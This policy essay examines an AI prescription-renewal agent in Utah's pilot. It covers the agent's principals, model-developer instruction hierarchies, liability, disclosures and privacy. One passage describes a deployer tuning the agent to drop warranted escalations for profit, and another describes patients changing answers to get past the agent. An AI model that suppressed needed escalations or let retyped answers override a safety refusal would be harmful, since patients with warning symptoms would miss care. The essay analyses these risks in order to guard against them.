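An agent has no career or savings, so the threat of losing them can't make it more careful. It can't resign, and the deployer can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. Its training may include everything a pharmacist learns about suspicious requests, but the deployer chooses the model and decides how to adjust it.

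The broker's duty is the easiest to transfer to software because it relies on fixed checks and on a firm that pays when they fail. The checker that holds a renewal agent's pharmacy key does a similar job. But when Knight's checks failed, the firm lost its own money, whereas a bad renewal hurts the patient, so the grantor has to make the deployer pay for failures. Decisions that need judgment, such as whether a symptom is serious, also need a licensed person who is responsible for them and can stop the agent.

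### What each party can make the agent do

Four parties influence a renewal agent, including the *model developer*, the company that trains the underlying language model.

| Party | What it can make the agent do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| User | Start a request, ask for a physician, or stop | Obtain a renewal that the rules forbid |
| Deployer | Ask questions a certain way, escalate more or less readily, use a different model, or shut down | Lawfully exceed the grantor's limits |
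| Grantor | Stop, or follow new limits, if it controls the key or the checker's rules; otherwise it must go through the deployer | See most conversations, or notice a change that nobody reports |
| Model developer | Refuse certain requests from every deployer's users | Verify one patient's history, or that a state has given permission |

The deployer has the most influence day to day. In its reply to the medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce claimed "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if the software missed its safety benchmarks. The state is unlikely to use such a strong, blunt power over the wording of a question about side effects.

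The agent has two principals. It acts for the patient when it collects her history and looks for a way to keep her treatment going, and for the state when it decides whether she meets the conditions for a renewal. If the two conflict, the agent should follow the state's limits on what it may authorize and the patient's interests on everything else, and it should not let the deployer's interests decide either.

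### How model developers rank instructions

The companies that train language models publish rules about whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts them into five levels, with the highest first:

1. **Root:** fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI sets and can vary between products or groups of users
3. **Developer:** instructions from the company that builds an application on the model, which for a renewal service is the deployer
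4. **User:** requests from the person using the application
5. **Guideline:** defaults that the context alone can override

Quoted text and the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. Regulators have no level of their own, so a notice the agent looked up on the Utah AI office's website would by default rank below the patient's request.

The deployer could still include Utah's limits in its instructions to the model. The limits would then take priority over the patient's instructions, as the state wants, but the deployer could delete them. OpenAI could instead set the limits at the system level, where the deployer couldn't delete them, but it would have to keep up with every state's list of medicines.

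The root rules require the model to avoid breaking the law, but this is of limited help because the model has only the deployer's word that Utah has made an exception to the usual ban on prescribing without a license. If the state ended the agreement, the model would not know unless someone told it. This is another reason to keep the grantor's limits in a separate checker.

OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it expects that those who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market." That makes sense for a writing assistant. But when an agent holds a permission its user lacks, competition can reward the less careful company, because a patient whom one service refuses may go to another that asks fewer questions. If the state has authorized only one service, a patient whom that service treats badly may have nowhere else to go.

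OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. But the division of authority has changed little. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

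Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also lists three sources of instructions: Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users. Regulators are not included. Claude should generally trust the three in that order, though the ranking isn't strict. The constitution also gives users some protections that a business can't remove, including two that a renewal agent needs. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk.

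### How the deployer becomes the real master

Doctronic charges patients in Utah $4 per renewal and offers a free video visit with a physician when the software doesn't clear a request, according to Medical Economics (2026). The free visit helps patients and keeps the company from refusing renewals in order to sell visits. But it also means that the company earns money from renewals and spends money on escalations.

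Suppose a video visit costs the company $20, every escalated patient takes one, and none of them pays the fee. Each escalation the company avoids is then worth $24. In the pilot's first results, out of every 1,000 requests, physicians considered about 90 escalations overly cautious and 190 appropriate. Tuning the agent to drop the 90 overly cautious ones would improve the company's finances by $2,160, and dropping 90 of the appropriate ones would add another $2,160. The company's accounts would not show which kind of escalation had been dropped.

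Doctronic says the fee covers the cost of verifying identities and retrieving records, so it may earn no profit on a renewal. But it has to verify the patient's identity before deciding on a renewal, so it bears that cost whether or not it approves one. The fee also seems inconsistent with the proposal attached to its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in which the company promised to verify identities at no cost to users.

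The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that it writes agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less." Doctronic's signed agreement has no clause that would do this. The state could require the same fee for every request, whatever the outcome, which would remove the $4 incentive. If the company paid its physicians a fixed monthly amount, an extra visit would cost it little, and most of the $20 incentive would disappear too.

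The design of an agent's questions and screens can have the same effect as tuning, and is harder to detect. Patients will report fewer symptoms if the agent asks "Any problems with your tablets?" than if it asks separately about dizziness, swollen ankles and chest pain. A deployer can also make a human physician harder to reach by putting the button at the bottom of the third screen. Neither choice changes the model, the list of medicines or the checker. The grantor should therefore approve the questions and the main screens along with the software, and treat a change to either as a change to the agent.

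A grantor can also have mixed motives. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety. The Department of Commerce replied that the state had no interest in any company's financial results. That may be true, but the AI office's mission includes fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, and an office that has announced a pilot would naturally like it to succeed. Publishing all the results, including the bad ones, is the best protection against this bias.

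### Would a duty of loyalty help?

The Cicero Institute's model bill tries to address the deployer's incentives directly. A company whose AI acts on its own or under supervision would owe each patient a professional duty of loyalty and have to act "solely in the best clinical interest of the patient." The bill would ban advertising during a clinical encounter. It would also bar a company from adjusting its software to favor an affiliated pharmacy, specialist or manufacturer, unless the patient gets a verifiable benefit, such as a lower price or faster treatment.

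The state could audit a company's referrals and prescriptions. If the company recommended its affiliates much more often than the regional average, the law would presume unlawful steering unless the company proved otherwise. This is the best part of the scheme, because a pattern across thousands of patients is easier to prove than a bad motive in one case.

Other provisions weaken it considerably. A company satisfies its duty of loyalty if it clearly discloses the financial tie when it makes the recommendation, even if a human doctor might reasonably have chosen something else, and few patients will shop around because of one line on a screen. A company can also justify favoring an affiliate by citing "enhanced convenience through vertical integration", which a company that owns a pharmacy can almost always claim.

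A company would use its stored snapshots of the software to rebut the presumption, but these can omit the language model that made the recommendation.

The steering rules also target the wrong incentive for a renewal service. Doctronic has an incentive to approve more requests and escalate fewer, whichever pharmacy fills the prescriptions. The general duty of loyalty would cover that, but the automatic presumption would not. A state adopting the bill could extend the audit to compare escalation rates with how often independent physicians think a case needs a human.

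The agent's job also involves more than loyalty to the patient. Loyalty does allow the agent to refuse her a drug that would harm her, because her clinical interest can differ from her wishes. But some restrictions, such as those on antibiotics, protect other people, and a company bound to act "solely" in her interest could argue that it may ignore them. The bill should make the duty of loyalty subject to limits that protect the public, much as a lawyer's loyalty to a client is subject to the duty of candor to the court.

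### Who is liable in Utah

Every order from Doctronic's agent lists a physician as the prescriber of record. One likely reason is that federal misbranding laws require a licensed practitioner to do the prescribing, a problem raised in articles on the pilot, including Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*.

When a clinician uses AI as an aid, most legal experts hold her responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. If she negligently follows bad advice, a patient can sue her just as if she had misread a test. This assumes that she makes a decision, but in the last phase of Doctronic's pilot, physicians would review only a sample of renewals, and the named physician would make no decision about the rest.

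In Section 15(D) of the agreement, Utah's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber." The promise applies only if the provider does not interact directly with the patient or with another health care provider.

A pharmacist who sees a doctor's name on an order will reasonably think a doctor stands behind it, though it would be harsh to discipline a physician for a decision she never saw. The condition about interaction also rewards the wrong behavior, because a physician keeps her protection if she contacts no one but may lose it if she calls a patient to ask about a side effect or discusses a dangerous combination with a pharmacist.

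The Utah office's FAQ says that every clinical agreement names professionals who are responsible for what the tool does, and that their licensing standards are "untouched." This does not contradict section 15(D), since a standard can stay in force while the division declines to enforce it. But a patient who read only the FAQ would think the division could discipline the doctor named on her prescription. The FAQ's list of changes to Doctronic's contract does not mention section 15(D).

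The waiver does not affect lawsuits, and the agreement preserves an injured patient's remedies against the company, but it is unclear how much those remedies are worth. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor, criticized the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum*, partly because Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability. She also objected that there were no plans for an independent evaluation, though the state has since begun one.

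In June 2026, Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*) that courts had not decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet."

The state has answered some of this criticism. According to the FAQ, companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Doctronic's signed agreement includes neither rule and requires only that the company have the financial resources to run the service responsibly. Doctronic says it has an AI malpractice policy and that the policy is the first of its kind.

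Self-insurance is a weak protection here. A company that insures itself pays claims out of its own money, and one faulty update could injure many patients at once. A young company might go bankrupt before paying most of them. The state should require outside insurance from any company that couldn't survive such an event.

Naming a physician can also affect who must warn the patient. Under the *learned intermediary doctrine*, a drug manufacturer usually meets its duty to warn by informing the prescriber, who then advises the patient. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that the doctrine works differently when AI assists a clinician than when it advises patients directly. A renewal that carries a physician's name but that no physician has read falls somewhere between the two. The manufacturer may have warned a prescriber who never speaks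 to the patient, so the deployer should make sure the agent passes on the warnings.

A better version of section 15(D) would protect the physician for decisions she had no chance to see, if she reviews her share of the cases, takes calls from pharmacists and patients, and can stop any order in her name. The company would accept liability for the decisions she didn't see.

### A renewal with a warning symptom

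Suppose the patient who takes amlodipine has six tablets left. While answering the agent's questions, she mentions that her chest felt tight twice last week when she climbed the stairs. The tightness may be harmless, but it could be a sign of heart disease that needs urgent care.

Her safety comes before the renewal. The agent should ask whether she has the feeling now and tell her to call 911 if she does, or if it comes back and doesn't quickly pass. Otherwise she should see a clinician the same day. Physicians should write this advice in advance so that the model doesn't have to improvise it.

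The agent may refuse to authorize the tablets, and in this case it must. It should tell her plainly that it refused because of the chest tightness and that a physician will decide. If it says only that it can't process her request, she might try another service and leave out the symptom.

The agent also owes her a proper handover. The physician should get her own words, her medication history and the number of tablets she has left, so that she doesn't have to start again. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes how an Axios reporter tried in January 2026 to renew a normally eligible prescription through Doctronic, which refused and transferred the reporter to a video chat. The agent should not advise the patient to stop taking amlodipine, since a sudden gap in treatment could be harmful too. The physician can approve a short supply while the patient gets her heart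 checked.

After seeing the refusal, she may type that it was probably only heartburn. She could be right, but if changing an answer restored the renewal, anyone could get past the agent by trying again. The agent should keep both answers and leave the case with the physician.

What the agent reports, and to whom, should depend on what each recipient needs:

- **The company's physician** needs the whole conversation, immediately.
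- **Her own doctor** should get a short note if she agrees, because a patient with a new heart symptom shouldn't have to remember to pass it on.
- **The state** needs only an anonymous entry in the monthly count of refusals, unless an earlier renewal by the agent may have contributed to the symptom. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm "resulting from" a renewal, but neither she nor the agent can tell what caused the tightness, so the company should report possible harm as well.
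- **Her insurer, her employer and other renewal services** should get nothing. The agreement forbids Doctronic to sell user data or use it for advertising, even after removing people's names.

A lawyer's duty of candor is a good guide here. She speaks to her client first and tells the court only what it needs to know. An agent that does the same can protect the patient without becoming an informant.

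### What to tell her before she starts

Utah requires disclosures about AI, data use and complaints, but the patient doesn't learn from them that her answers may lead to a refusal, or whether a physician will review the renewal first.

The Cicero Institute's bill is more explicit on the second point. Before an autonomous service treated a patient, she would have to acknowledge that it "does not include routine human clinical oversight." If the company had only a provisional license, it would also have to tell her that the law may limit her damages. But a patient with three tablets left will probably click "I agree" to almost anything, so her acknowledgment is weak evidence that she accepts the risk and should not reduce the deployer's responsibility.

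A useful notice would be short enough to read on a phone:

> You are talking to an AI system run by a private company. It can renew some prescriptions under state rules. If your answers suggest that a renewal may be unsafe, the system will refuse it and send your answers to a doctor, even if you change them later. A doctor's name will be on your prescription, but that doctor may not check it before you get your medicine. You can ask to speak to a doctor at any time for free.

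The service should add what it charges, any financial tie to a pharmacy it recommends, and a link to the details about data and complaints.

### Trust and privacy

The sentence about refusals is honest, but it may lead some patients to hide their symptoms. How many do so probably depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 people who request a renewal have a warning symptom, and compare three arrangements, with figures invented for illustration:

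| Arrangement | Patients who hide the symptom | Patients whose symptom a physician hears about |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can buy the drug without questions | Nobody asks | 0 |
| A refusal ends the conversation | 40 | 60 |
| A refusal brings a free call from a physician the same day, and a short supply if it is safe | 10 | 90 |

Even the harsh version protects more patients than having no gatekeeper, but the third version protects 50% more patients than the harsh one. A state can measure the real figures with the blinded interviews described earlier, in which a clinician questions a sample of patients again. If a patient reports a symptom to the clinician but not to the agent, either she hid it from the agent or the agent failed to ask about it.

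Even when the agent makes no mistakes, a patient can miss the chance to have other health problems found. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for such problems. An agent that renews the prescription removes that reason to visit, and its questions about blood pressure won't reveal a suspicious mole. Limiting the number of renewals between visits preserves some of these checks.

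Privacy is harder to restore than trust because an agent's log keeps every word of an awkward conversation that a pharmacist may forget within a week, including symptoms the patient later took back. Investigators need those records, so the deployer can't delete them. It can keep them separate from the rest of its business, let only clinicians and auditors open them, and show the patient who has opened them. A subpoena or a data breach could still expose them.

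For blood-pressure tablets, the exchange is reasonable. The agent needs to tell very few people about a refusal, and the patient and the state usually both want her to take a drug that is safe for her. With a drug that people misuse, their interests diverge. Other services would need to know about each refusal, or a dealer could try them one after another. But one suspicious answer would then count against a patient in real pain at all of them. She should at least be able to argue her case to a human who can change the decision.
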